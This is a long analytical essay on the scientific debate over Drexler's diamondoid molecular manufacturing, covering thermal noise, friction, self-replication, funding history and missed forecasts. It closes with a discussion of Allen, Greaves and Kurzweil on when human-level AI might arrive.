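Boltzmann's constant is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and room temperature is about 300 K. At a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre (N/m), a force of one billionth of a newton moves the tip by 0.1 nanometres. For comparison, the bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is 0.154 nanometres long.

Suppose the tip has to be within 0.1 nanometres of its target along one axis. The errors follow a bell curve, so the miss rates at 300 K are:

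| Stiffness (N/m) | Typical error (nm) | Chance of missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 62 percent |
| 1 | 0.064 | 12 percent |
| 5 | 0.029 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 | 0.020 | about 1 in a million |
| 21 | 0.014 | about 1 in a trillion |

Stiffness makes an enormous difference. Roughly doubling it from 10 to 21 N/m reduces the misses by a factor of a million. So Drexler had a good reason to want thick, stiff arms, and his hope of one error in a trillion was reasonable as far as heat is concerned. (The tip can also wander along the second sideways axis. With a circular target of the same radius, the 10 N/m arm would miss about six times in a million.)

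But a part made of diamond isn't necessarily stiff. By the standard formula for a bending beam, a solid diamond rod 100 nanometres long, held firmly at one end, has to be about 16 nanometres thick for its free end to have a stiffness of 10 N/m. Bending stiffness depends on the fourth power of thickness, so a rod only 5 nanometres thick has a stiffness of about 0.1 N/m and misses most of the time. Protein is very roughly a thousand times less stiff than diamond, so a protein rod would have to be about 90 nanometres thick, nearly as thick as it is long.

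Both sides could sound right because a part's stiffness depends on its size and shape as well as its material. Freitas and Merkle said that diamond is very stiff, and Jones replied in 2009 that diamondoid machines would be "rather floppy" at room temperature because they wouldn't be built from large blocks. A stubby arm can be accurate enough, but small or slender parts may not be.

Some of Jones's transhumanist readers pointed out that scanning probe microscopes already position atoms precisely at room temperature. Sugimoto's group used one to write "Si" in individual atoms in 2008. This is good evidence that heat doesn't rule out precise positioning. But a microscope is a large instrument with a sturdy needle, and an arm 100 nanometres long would have a much smaller margin of stiffness.

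In *Soft Machines*, Jones accepted that *Nanosystems* treats thermal noise correctly and shows that the tip of an arm can stay within an atom's width of its target. He objected that Drexler had applied the calculation to only one component. A machine also has gears, bearings and mountings, and all of them shake. The simulations he had seen fixed the machine to points that could not move, but a real mounting would wobble as much as the part it held.

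When components are attached end to end, their flexibility adds up. Ten components of 10 N/m each have a combined stiffness of only 1 N/m, so a tip at the end of the chain would miss about one time in eight. An engineer could stiffen the chain by bracing it or making every component thicker, but this takes up space that the next component may need. Nobody can tell from the formula whether a complete design would fit together, so Jones asked for simulations of whole machines, including their mountings, at realistic temperatures.

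The company Nanorex released software for simulating rigid molecular machines, but Jones told h+ Magazine that this work seemed to have stopped around 2008. The Foresight Institute was founded to promote the technology, but its *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, which reprints part of the interview, concedes that the issues Jones raised "remain largely unanswered".

### Would small diamonds turn into graphite?

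Graphite is the most stable form of carbon at ordinary pressure, and diamond lasts only because its atoms can't easily rearrange themselves. Atoms at the surface are freer to move than those inside, and a tiny part has a lot of surface for its size. Jones worried that the gears in Drexler's drawings would not keep their shape. He cited 2003 calculations by Jean-Yves Raty and colleagues in which the surfaces of diamond particles 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres across rearranged spontaneously, even at low temperature.

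Freitas and Merkle replied that most small diamonds do not turn to graphite if they are "properly passivated", meaning that something, usually hydrogen, caps the dangling bonds. This is a good answer to the calculation Jones cited, because the particles that rearranged in it had bare surfaces. Adamantane, the ten-carbon cage in the Ottawa group's tools, is in effect the smallest hydrogen-capped piece of diamond. One of Jones's readers pointed out that chemists can melt it at 270 °C and let it crystallise again without it turning to graphite.

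A more recent experiment also favours Freitas and Merkle. In 2025, Jiarui Fu and colleagues at the University of Tokyo reported in Science that they had turned adamantane into diamond crystals up to 10 nanometres across by firing an electron beam at it, at temperatures between about 100 K and room temperature. Diamond grew even though the beam breaks carbon–hydrogen bonds, which might have been expected to leave disordered, graphite-like carbon.

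These are all compact lumps, whereas a gear has teeth, a hole through the middle and often strained bonds. Jones told a commenter that he expected the limits to apply to shapes that depart from simple compact clusters. Such a part might still be usable if it is metastable, meaning that a more stable arrangement exists but the atoms need a lot of energy to reach it. Whether they get that energy depends on how hot the part becomes, and friction heats moving parts.

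### Friction

The most encouraging experiments for Drexler's supporters were on friction. When two crystals with matching patterns of atoms slide over each other, the bumps on one settle into the hollows of the other, like stacked egg boxes, and have to climb out together. If the patterns don't match, some bumps climb while others descend, and the forces mostly cancel, an effect physicists call superlubricity. In their 2004 book, Freitas and Merkle cited an experiment in which John Cumings and Alex Zettl slid one carbon nanotube inside another with almost no friction. They also pointed out that existing micrometre-scale machines stick partly because their surfaces are rough at the molecular scale, whereas surfaces built atom by atom would not be.

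Experiments since then have made superlubricity look more practical. In 2022, Deli Peng and colleagues reported in National Science Review that they had slid a micrometre-sized flake of graphite over diamond-like carbon for 100 kilometres in ordinary air, at up to 2.5 metres a second, without wear. Small, dry surfaces therefore do not always stick.

Jones had never denied this. He questioned the phrase "properly designed rigid nanomachinery" in Freitas and Merkle's letter. Superlubricity needs surfaces stiff enough not to adjust to each other, and small parts may be too flexible. He was also concerned that the motion driving the machine would lose energy. A bond that stretches only slightly behaves like a perfect spring and its vibrations stay separate, but if it stretches further, the vibrations mix and some of the energy that was turning a gear becomes heat. According to Soft Machines,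 a 1992 simulation of sliding diamond surfaces had already found much more friction than *Nanosystems* estimated.

The two sides argued about this in a public debate at the University of Nottingham in August 2005 (transcript in Scott, Jones and Moriarty, 2005, *Nanotechnology*). John Storrs Hall, the chief scientist of Nanorex, showed simulations of a bearing and of a planetary gear that could be over 90 percent efficient. He said it was easy to design a machine that would overheat in milliseconds, but that other designs seemed able to exceed 99 percent efficiency. If ten gears are connected in a row, about 35 percent of the power reaches the end when each is 90 percent efficient, compared with about 90 percent when each is 99 percent efficient. Hall also expected these machines to have at least a million times the power density of large ones, so even a one percent loss could produce a lot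 of heat in a small space.

Then a member of the audience, Peter Feibelman, asked how far anyone could trust the simulations. They rely on force fields, simplified formulas for how atoms push and pull on one another, and in his experience most were terrible. Hall agreed that existing ones gave very poor results in many of the situations he cared about. He was developing a better one but said he would not trust his life to it until experiments had confirmed it. The efficiency figures he had just given were therefore provisional.

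### Proteins, housings and the door problem

The stickiness of proteins mainly affects medical robots. Freitas and Merkle argued that engineers can coat a surface so that proteins don't stick, that diamond particles are chemically inert and harmless to the body, and that the gears would be inside sealed housings anyway.

Jones knew these coatings well because he worked on polymers. The usual coating is a brush of water-loving polymer chains. He wrote in Soft Machines that this works fairly well in a test tube but much less well in the body, where drug capsules coated this way are still cleared from the blood fairly quickly. He also thought that Freitas and Merkle had misunderstood why diamond coatings are safe in implants. Proteins do stick to them, but blood tolerates the coatings because the first protein to stick is mostly albumin, which, unlike fibrinogen, does not encourage clotting.

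A sealed housing is a better answer, since albumin on the outside of a robot doesn't matter much if the gears are clean. But a robot that repairs cells has to take molecules in and pass them out, so its housing needs an opening. Freitas and Merkle remarked that most manufactured objects are made in cleaner surroundings than they are used in. Jones agreed and gave the example of a computer chip, which is made in a clean room and works in a dusty office. The chip survives because only electrical signals go in and out of its package.

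Drexler had a design for bringing molecules into the machinery from the liquid outside. David Forrest of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing presented it at Nottingham. It is a rotor with pockets around its edge, each shaped to hold one kind of molecule. The right molecules drift into the pockets and stick, and the rotor turns and carries them inside to a conveyor. Molecules that don't fit stay outside. Jones called this a rough sketch. Cells have pumps that do something similar, but he argued that these work because they are flexible, and that they don't have to be very accurate. A calcium pump can let through the occasional sodium ion without harm, whereas a stray oxygen or water molecule could react with an exposed part of Drexler's machinery and damage it permanently.

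Jones demanded too much when he asked for a valve that keeps out oxygen and water with 100 percent efficiency. In the comments under the same post, he told someone else that thermodynamics forbids perfect separation. A fairer test is whether a valve could let in so few stray molecules that the machine can tolerate or remove them.

That would still be very demanding for a factory. The one-kilogram object in Drexler's 1992 design contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms if it is all carbon. If the factory makes it from acetylene, which has two carbon atoms per molecule, and one molecule in a trillion is the wrong kind, about 25 trillion wrong molecules get in. But they would be spread over a huge number of production lines, and a factory could use several filters in a row. If two filters each let through one stray molecule in a million, and they fail independently, only one in a trillion gets past both.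 So the problem may be soluble, at least for a factory with purified ingredients. Jones's objection is much harder to answer for a robot in the bloodstream, which has to pick its molecules out of thousands of others and has much less room for filters.

### What living cells prove

Both sides appealed to biology. Drexler had argued in *Engines of Creation* that molecular machines must be possible because cells are full of them. The ribosome reads instructions from a strand of RNA and links amino acids in the specified order, which is much like what an assembler would do. Jones accepted this argument and called it perhaps the best one for a radical form of nanotechnology.

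He denied that it supported Drexler's particular machines. A full-sized machine obeys Newton's second law in its familiar form, force equals mass times acceleration. A molecular machine in water is governed mainly by drag and the random kicks of the surrounding water, and its mass hardly matters. Even a bacterium coasts for less than the width of an atom when it stops swimming. Cells depend on both the drag and the kicks. Jones told the Nottingham audience that a muscle molecule changes shape because water molecules hit it. Parts of a cell assemble themselves because the kicks keep bringing them together in different combinations until matching sticky patches meet. Freitas and Merkle counted it as an advantage that diamondoid motors would not need this thermal noise. Jones replied that the noise would probably harm those motors, and that they could not escape it in the body.

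Hall tried to use biology to argue the opposite. He pointed out that bacteria have propellers, although fish don't, and cats and dogs don't have wheels. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, has an electric motor and a rotating shaft. If evolution produced rotating machinery only at the nanoscale, he argued, perhaps physics favours mechanical engineering at that scale. The argument is clever but not very convincing. Animals may lack wheels because blood vessels and nerves can't cross a joint that keeps turning. And the shaft in ATP synthase is protein, so it shows that a soft shaft can turn in water, which Jones already believed. Jones used the same enzyme as an example because it is soft yet converts energy with more than 95 percent efficiency.

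The absence of rigid machines in cells doesn't show that they can't work, either. Evolution reaches a design only through small changes that each leave the organism alive, and every organism has to grow in water, so evolution could never have tested diamond gears in a vacuum. Jones told the Nottingham audience that he was talking about 300 K with water around, and that a machine in a vacuum at 3 K would face different constraints.

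Freitas and Merkle also had a good reply to the charge that robot arms at this scale naively copy human engineering. The arms resemble those of large robots because the task is the same. To move a molecule by 100 nanometres, a crystal that changes length under a voltage, as in a scanning microscope, would have to be 10,000 nanometres long, because it moves by about 1 percent of its own length. A jointed arm 200 or 300 nanometres long could do the same job.

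So biology proves that molecular machines are possible but gives almost no evidence on whether rigid ones are. It gives some evidence about which kind is easier to develop, and on that question Jones's view has held up well. *Nanotechnology* (1995), a notebook page that the statistician Cosma Shalizi last revised in July 2026, began as an enthusiastic summary of Drexler's ideas. Shalizi now writes that molecular technology exists and keeps improving, but that even people whom Drexler inspired ended up working on things that were "more wet, stochastic and dirty". He still thinks rigid machines were worth pursuing.

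### Would a cold factory matter?

Jones said at Nottingham that he could imagine Drexler's technology working in an ultrahigh vacuum at 3 K. The first successful steps toward it came in almost exactly those conditions, at about 4 K, though the Ottawa group later removed silicon atoms at 77 K as well. Jones also claimed that machines confined to such conditions would have almost no economic importance, which is much easier to dispute.

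His transhumanist readers immediately objected that a factory doesn't have to operate in the same conditions as its products. It could keep a vacuum inside, stay cold, and make solar cells or computer parts that work in a warm room. One reader thought a few millimetres of shielding might be enough to keep the air out. Another wrote that a pump could always remove all the unwanted atoms, and someone replied that the writer seemed never to have worked with vacuums, which are expensive and never complete.

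Cooling takes much more energy at lower temperatures. Even an ideal refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 K to a room at 300 K, but only about three to move it from 77 K. Real refrigerators need several times more. Friction in a cold factory therefore wastes energy twice, first when the machines produce heat and again when the refrigerator removes it. A factory at 4 K would probably have to make something very valuable, such as computer parts that couldn't be made any other way. One at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, might be able to make cheaper products.

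Jones's "virtually nil" is therefore too strong for factories, but it is close to right for the robots Kurzweil wanted to send through the bloodstream, since they can't be kept cold or in a vacuum. Needing those conditions would also rule out most versions of grey goo, because a replicator that stops working in warm air can't spread across a field. It would protect us much less against a person or an AI that owned the factory and used it to build weapons.

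## Do calculations for unbuilt machines count as evidence?

Nobody has built a diamondoid gear, so the case for a factory full of them depends on calculation. Some critics dismissed it for that reason alone. In August 2010 Scott Locklin, a physicist working in finance, published a blog post called "Nano-nonsense: 25 years of charlatanry". He complained mainly that Drexler's ideas had produced no device in 25 years and had contributed nothing useful to science or engineering.

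LessWrong readers disagreed about the post. One supporter of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them), who had been waiting for nanotechnology since before many of the others were born, found Locklin convincing. Another reader pointed out that Locklin hinted at serious errors in Drexler's physics without specifying them, and accepted that something with similar powers might arrive eventually. Unspecified errors don't refute the calculations, and the lack of a device counts against them only if someone should have built one by 2010.

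### What exploratory engineering can establish

Drexler explained his method, exploratory engineering, in an appendix to *Nanosystems*. In a 2004 essay on the website Nanotechnology Now, Chris Phoenix described the method as a bridge between science and engineering. Scientists test theories, and engineers use the theories that are reliable enough to give predictable results. An exploratory engineer applies the same theories to a machine that no existing tool can make.

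A design for a machine that nobody is about to build doesn't have to be cheap or efficient. It has to be easy to analyse, and the designer can leave wide margins for error. Drexler counted 150 million atoms in his assembler but assumed a billion, so his estimate of the copying time could still hold if the true number were more than six times his count. If such calculations are right, they give a lower limit on what people could eventually do, but they don't show when or how people would do it.

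Drexler's favourite precedent was Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who published the mathematics of space rockets in 1903:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

A rocket that burns hydrogen and oxygen has an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second. Reaching orbit takes a change in speed of about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance, so the rocket has to weigh about 8.5 times as much at launch as when it reaches orbit. Tsiolkovsky's equation, published 54 years before Sputnik, showed that this was difficult but not absurd.

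The comparison gives Drexler limited help. Tsiolkovsky's equation needs only a few numbers, and people had been firing gunpowder rockets for centuries. A molecular factory depends on many separate reactions and mechanisms, most of them untried. A wide margin protects against a mistake in a quantity, such as the strength of a part, but not against a reaction that makes the wrong product.

An argument in the comments on the LessWrong post *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* includes an example of each kind of problem. A commenter who had done a PhD with scanning tunnelling microscopes warned that a molecular ratchet feeding atoms to a machine would sometimes slip backwards. Someone replied that using 20 times the typical thermal energy on each step would make the chance of this practically zero. The chance would be roughly e⁻²⁰ per step, or two in a billion, so a ratchet making a million steps a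 second would slip about every eight minutes. Using 28 times the thermal energy brings the chance below one in a trillion, so a modest increase in energy solves this problem. The commenter also warned that most small clusters of atoms can settle into several different shapes, and that anything energetic enough to be useful will knock them from one to another. No general formula predicts whether a particular part will do this.

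Calculations for one material don't automatically apply to another, either, as Moriarty complains in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*.

### Yudkowsky's defence

Some people called molecular manufacturing pseudoscience because nobody had ever seen a nanofactory. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?*, answered that the same reasoning would have condemned the Wright brothers, since every earlier powered flying machine had crashed. "Flying machines crash" only describes what people have seen. A theory of aerodynamics good enough to calculate why the earlier machines crashed would also predict that the Wrights' machine would fly. Yudkowsky argued that when an observed pattern conflicts with a deeper theory, we should trust the theory.

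He was right about this, and it answers the crudest version of Locklin's complaint. But Yudkowsky claimed much less for a whole factory than for a single gear. Nobody had calculated a factory's behaviour atom by atom, so he called its feasibility "merely a best guess" and said that such reasoning sometimes goes wrong.

He also offered a weaker argument on Drexler's behalf, that anyone who says a simulated gear would behave differently in reality must either know of a flaw in the simulation or be inventing new physics. But people did know of a flaw. Hall had already admitted at Nottingham that the available force fields were often very poor. One of Yudkowsky's readers added that researchers normally tune force fields to match a material they can measure, and that someone can get more or less any result by choosing the force field. Nobody had a diamondoid gear to measure. A critic could therefore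 doubt the simulations while accepting all of known physics.

### Closing the loops

In *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing* (1994), the computer scientist Nick Szabo discussed two designs in *Nanosystems* for an assembler that copies itself, and found a more specific gap. Drexler had argued from general quantities, such as how freely and how often the arms could move. Szabo credited Tim May, who was sympathetic to the subject, with the observation that counting operations is much easier than designing a machine that gets every one of them right, possibly trillions in a row.

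To copy itself, a machine has to make all its own parts. Each part needs a tool to make it, and the machine has to make that tool too. The chain of tools must loop back on itself, so that nothing has to come from outside. A design might be able to make 99 percent of its parts but not a particular ratchet. If the designer adds a special arm to build the ratchet, the arm has parts of its own, and some of those may need new tools. Szabo worried that closing the last 1 percent of the loops might open more of them than it closed. There might be no arrangement of, say, 10 million carbon atoms that could copy itself.

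Hobbyists get round this problem at ordinary scale. The RepRap 3D printer, which first printed a set of parts for a copy of itself in 2008, makes many of its own plastic parts, and its owner buys the motors and electronics. With assemblers, however, 1 percent of a ton is ten kilograms of molecular machinery that nobody sells.

Szabo admitted that nobody had a good theory of how complex a self-copying machine has to be. He also gave a reason to think he might be too pessimistic. Life appeared within a few hundred million years of the Earth cooling, so there may be a huge number of ways for molecules to reproduce, at least in biology. He also thought computers might search through designs far too complicated for any engineer to understand.

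He expected very fast molecular machines that make one class of product and can't copy themselves. Each machine in Drexler's main factory design is already like that, so the argument counts most against the free-floating assembler, but it also applies to the factory. According to Open Philanthropy, *Nanosystems* also proposes production systems that double the capital stock in less than 10⁴ seconds, or under three hours. A factory that does this has to close its loops too, although it can spread them over a much bigger machine.

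Jones made a similar complaint in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*. He wrote that many vital components were still "black boxes", meaning that Drexler says what the component should do without working out how. One of his readers thought it unreasonable to expect a complete blueprint from a visionary. Moriarty replied that a vision without hard science behind it is science fiction.

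The reader's defence works for a research proposal, since nobody solves every problem before starting. It works less well for the claim that the factory is feasible, because every essential box needs a working mechanism. Suppose there are 20 boxes, each with one proposed mechanism that is 95 percent likely to work, independently of the others. The whole machine has a 36 percent chance of working. If each box has a second, independent candidate that is just as good, the chance rises to 95 percent. The factory's feasibility therefore depends heavily on how many alternatives the designers have, and *Nanosystems* can't establish that number for components it doesn't describe.

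### What the reviewers found

An official technical review might have settled some of this. A House version of the 2003 US nanotechnology law asked for a study of molecular manufacturing, but the final law asked for one of "molecular self-assembly" instead. The New Atlantis, a US magazine about technology and society, called for the government to reinstate the original study, arguing that people could stop worrying about Drexler's machines if it proved him wrong, and that there was a lot of work to do if it proved him right.

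The reviews that took place were brief, according to Open Philanthropy's summary of them. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society discussed such machines on two pages and said that it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that they were possible. Its search was too brief to support a confident verdict. Its sources were the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of George Whitesides, a Harvard chemist.

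The US National Academies, reporting in 2006 at the request of Congress, spent four pages on the subject and reached a more careful conclusion. They identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but said that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such systems might attain "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". They thought Drexler's questions lay outside both ordinary science, which looks for new knowledge, and ordinary engineering, which designs things people can build fairly soon. They recommended funding experiments that would connect with the theory. This was good advice, because most of the unknowns could be resolved only by experiment.

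Open Philanthropy reviewed molecular manufacturing in 2015 and found no scientific consensus on whether it was feasible even in principle. It knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation. The review drew mainly on five interviews, one of them with Open Philanthropy's own scientific adviser, Marblestone. Most of the five interviewees found some form of the technology plausible in principle, but Open Philanthropy did not examine the technical arguments itself.

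Most scientists had not evaluated Drexler's case. Moriarty wrote in the comments on Jones's post that he and Jones were among the small minority of physicists who had read *Nanosystems*. He said the great majority of the nanoscale scientists at a workshop he had recently attended knew nothing of Drexler's work beyond grey goo.

### Was it neglect, or was it difficulty?

Drexler's supporters said the devices didn't exist because nobody had paid for them. The United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. A history on the blog Trial and Error puts its annual spending at roughly $500 million in 2001 and nearly $2 billion by 2010, with a total above $40 billion by 2023. Very little of this went to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology. In *Nano a Gigantic Label* (2003), he complained that the word had become "little more than a marketing term" for research that scientists had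 been doing for decades.

He was right about the label. The Conversation's *The BS and the science of nanotechnology* describes how materials scientists, chemists and even toxicologists became nanotechnologists almost overnight because funding was available, while Drexler was marginalised. Open Philanthropy found no focused programme on molecular manufacturing in the 2015 US federal budget, which gave the National Nanotechnology Initiative more than $1.5 billion. Among private organisations, the Foresight Institute took in $814,135 in 2013 and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing $2,194.

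Jones thought progress was slow mainly because the science was hard, though he agreed that ambitious and uncertain projects have trouble getting grants. He estimated that $150 million over ten years would make the field grow significantly. That is $15 million a year, or about 1 percent of the 2015 federal nanotechnology budget.

*Quantum vs nano* (2023) finds that the usual story, which blames Smalley and hostile funders, doesn't fully explain why molecular manufacturing received so little money. It compares the field with quantum computing, which also began in the 1980s with little money and few researchers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly, which would break widely used codes. This gave governments a reason to fund the research, and physicists could publish useful work with two or three quantum bits. Molecular manufacturing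 had no equivalent, because a machine that can place six atoms is of little use to anyone who wants a factory.

*Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* gives a commercial version of the same point. Private investors would have to wait perhaps 10 to 20 years, and the pioneers might not keep the profits, because the first assemblers would help to make better ones. The post's main explanation is that the United States lost the ability to run anything like the Manhattan Project after about 1969, which it attributes partly to the decline of Christianity. One reader found that turn weird and suggested that reality was perhaps "just disapointing" and that the problem was harder than people had expected.

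Locklin had also criticised quantum computing and nuclear fusion as premature, and one of the LessWrong readers thought the comparison reflected well on Drexler. Both fields have since passed important tests. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, and in 2024 Google showed that quantum error correction could improve as the system grew. Neither field has a commercial machine that does what its founders hoped, but twenty-five years without a device was clearly weak evidence against them. It is weak evidence against molecular manufacturing too, though Drexler's supporters mostly lacked the measured progress that fusion and quantum researchers could point to.

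One commenter on the forecast post asked how anyone could tell whether this technology is merely difficult or impossible, since experimenters would struggle to control a handful of atoms in either case. Neglect, difficulty and impossibility should lead to different results once someone funded the work. If neglect was the main problem, a small team with steady funding should quickly overtake everyone else, and its progress should speed up. If the science is hard, the team should succeed slowly and keep meeting new problems with each surface and each tool. If the machines are impossible, the team should keep running into the same obstacle even with better instruments.

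Two companies provide a partial test. Jim Von Ehr, a software entrepreneur, founded Zyvex in Texas in 1997 to build an assembler. DARPA, the American military research agency, later supported its work on removing hydrogen atoms from silicon. In 2022 Zyvex's successor, Zyvex Labs, had still not built an assembler, but it began selling a machine that uses this method to draw patterns with atomic precision, mainly for people making quantum devices.

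CBN Nano Technologies, the Ottawa firm, went further and reported in 2026 that it had placed pairs of carbon atoms. Money and a clear goal evidently helped, because no university group had done the same. But the results came nine years after the Canadian Bank Note Company bought the firm, and a tool that worked well on one silicon surface failed about half the time on another. Progress therefore seems to have been slow much more because the science is hard than because it was neglected. If other laboratories repeat the results, they will also disprove the claim that mechanosynthesis is impossible, but they provide very little evidence about whether a molecular factory is possible.

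### From soft machines to hard ones

Critics also attributed the slow progress to a missing intermediate stage in Drexler's preferred route. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015) records how he hoped to supply it. The first machine would be a sort of 3D printer made of biological molecules, working in solution and moving in steps of about a nanometre. Its head would uncover a chosen site on a surface, and a building block drifting in the liquid would attach there without the machine having to pick it up.

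Drexler acknowledged that such a printer would be too floppy to position small molecules accurately. It would build a better device, which would build a still better one. At an intermediate stage, a machine would control a molecule's position but still rely on random motion to turn it the right way round. Engineers would keep the solvent as long as possible, since molecules move through it on their own, and then gradually phase it out. The last machines would be dry factories that work with hard materials.

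Drexler called this a continuous gradient from soft machines, which are hard to design and easy to make, to hard machines, which are easy to design and impossible to make. He had written little about the change from wet to dry. Jones doubted that anyone could develop the hard systems from the soft ones, although he too preferred to start with the soft ones. Moriarty, who had criticised Freitas and Merkle's chemistry in detail, was more enthusiastic about their route, which starts with microscope probes.

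Work on soft machines, made of materials such as protein and DNA, has gone extremely well. Drexler proposed designing new proteins as a first step toward molecular manufacturing in a 1981 paper, and in 2024 David Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing them by computer. Other researchers fold DNA into shapes containing millions of atoms. Yet there is no published case of a soft machine building a stiffer one that then builds one stiffer still. We would expect this if Jones is right, but also if the neglect explanation is right, because protein designers have plenty of valuable work to do in water and nobody pays them to work outside it.

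### Hanson, Drexler and the dates

Robin Hanson accepted the physics but still thought the technology was a long way off. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, a review of Drexler's 2013 book *Radical Abundance*, he calls Drexler one of his heroes and says that little in *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong. But calculating what a mature technology could do doesn't tell you how quickly it will be developed. Hanson guessed that in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation* the world had come 10 to 30 percent of the way, with no sign of acceleration, and had one to three centuries to go. (At a constant rate, his figures give 63 to 243 years.) He also complained that Drexler gave no real argument for expecting a sudden arrival.

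Drexler replied three weeks later that Hanson was measuring the wrong thing, because extrapolating from "nanotechnology" treated a marketing label as a research programme. Chemists and molecular biologists, he said, had meanwhile gone from precise structures of hundreds of atoms to structures of many millions. He said he had described what could happen and did not recall predicting when it would.

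Hanson conceded, fairly, that Drexler had not pushed the claim about timing. Peter, in a 2013 review of *Radical Abundance* on the Bayesian Investor Blog, also found the book more cautious than its predecessors. But according to the description of the book on the website of Drexler's Oxford institute, "we will soon have the power" to make far more of what people want, so readers had some reason to expect it soon.

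Hanson did not concede that the technology would arrive suddenly. The book's discussion of wars and terrorism depends on a sudden arrival, and the main reason it gives is that people could send designs around the world as digital files. Hanson replied that people already share novels, music and software that way, and that novels and music have not improved rapidly as a result. His objection is a good one, because a factory that could copy itself in hours would spread quickly once it existed, but that wouldn't speed up the research needed to build the first one.

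Others gave dates, and several have passed. The least cautious came from a technology blogger who was repeating futurists' predictions, and who recommended Jones's Spectrum article to readers in January 2014.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986: assemblers in 30 years, according to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* | 2016 | No assembler |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, about 2005: a fabricator "within a decade" is plausible | About 2015 | No fabricator |
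| Hanson, 2013: one to three centuries to go | 2113 to 2313 | Too early to judge |
| Technology blogger, 2014: advanced molecular manufacturing, if futurists are right | About 2025 | Not achieved; the Ottawa firm has placed pairs and short chains of carbon atoms |
| Drexler, January 2015: no nanofactory expected within ten years | 2025 | Correct |

Drexler added in 2015 that a well-organised, properly focused project might manage it within the ten years. Nobody ran such a project, so the claim is still untested, and supporters can keep making it as long as nobody funds one. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology has less excuse, since it added "maybe even sooner" when nobody had demonstrated a single reaction from *Nanosystems*.

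The calculations were never about dates, so the missed dates don't refute them. But they suggest that the people who knew the designs best had underestimated how much work was left, and therefore how much unsolved work the black boxes contained. Outsiders found this no easier to judge. In 2007 one of Yudkowsky's readers, who went by Stuart, compared nanotechnology with flight in 1900, just before the Wright brothers, and AI with flight in 1200, because nobody really understood intelligence. Asked about this years later, he said he no longer agreed with the comparison for AI.

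## Is human-level AI possible, and would anyone build it?

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves brought a doubt like Stuart's to a much bigger audience. They argued in MIT Technology Review that human-level AI was too hard to achieve by 2045, the year Kurzweil had predicted for the singularity.

Earlier that year, Nick Szabo had argued that general intelligence doesn't exist, in machines or in people, and Charles Stross had argued that nobody would want a machine with a mind like ours. If either is right, the first premise of Chalmers's argument fails. Allen and Greaves disputed only the date, and Chalmers's "before long" allows for centuries.

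### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, accepted that machines might overtake people one day, but thought people would still be wondering about it at the end of the century. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, set out their reasoning in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. In simplified form it runs:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
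2. People could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, by copying a brain, or by writing something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration in brain science, which is unlikely.
4. Copying a brain would take much of the same understanding.
5. AI research is far from writing an equivalent from scratch, and it isn't improving exponentially.

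So human-level AI will not arrive by 2045.

Allen and Greaves expected slow progress because of a "complexity brake". They argued that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. A computer's memory has billions of identical transistors, but they thought that evolution and the environment had refined every circuit in the brain individually. They concluded that understanding the brain was "getting harder as we learn more". The economist Arnold Kling, who quoted the passage in *The Complexity Brake*, thought the same was true of cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that Newton had made a hopelessly complicated world simpler, and another replied that Newton had revealed complexity nobody knew about.

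Both readers have a point, but neither helps much in estimating the date, because we can know that a job is getting harder without knowing how much of it is left. AI Impacts made this criticism of the whole article, which gives no measurements of progress in brain science or AI.

Kurzweil replied a week later. *Kurzweil responds* (2011) opens with his complaint that Allen had apparently not read his book, and the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces much of the rest. Allen and Greaves had written that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns was not a physical law and would work until it didn't. Kurzweil compared it to thermodynamics. A gas as a whole behaves very predictably even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule, and he thought technology as a whole was predictable in the same way, even though single projects were not. He argued that when one technology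 reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, researchers develop the next.

The comparison with a gas is poor. A gas is predictable because its behaviour averages over a huge number of molecules, whereas progress in computing has depended on a handful of technologies and on how much companies chose to spend. Even a perfect forecast of computing power wouldn't rebut the first step of the argument, that fast hardware isn't enough.

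Kurzweil's better reply was that the genome is too small to specify each of the brain's connections, so the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns many times. Identifying one of the brain's 86 billion or so neurons takes 37 bits, so a list of 100 trillion connections would take up about 460 trillion bytes. The human genome holds less than a billion bytes, and Kurzweil thought the design information in it came to only tens of millions of bytes. Experience adds a lot more information, he wrote, but an AI system can learn from experience too.

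This shows that evolution didn't design every circuit separately, but not that anyone can find the design, because a short set of rules may be very hard to work out from what it produces. The biologist PZ Myers had made another complaint in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). Kurzweil claimed that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially, but he never said how much people already knew or needed to know. Without those two numbers, Myers saw no reason to prefer Kurzweil's date to one 5 or 50 years away.

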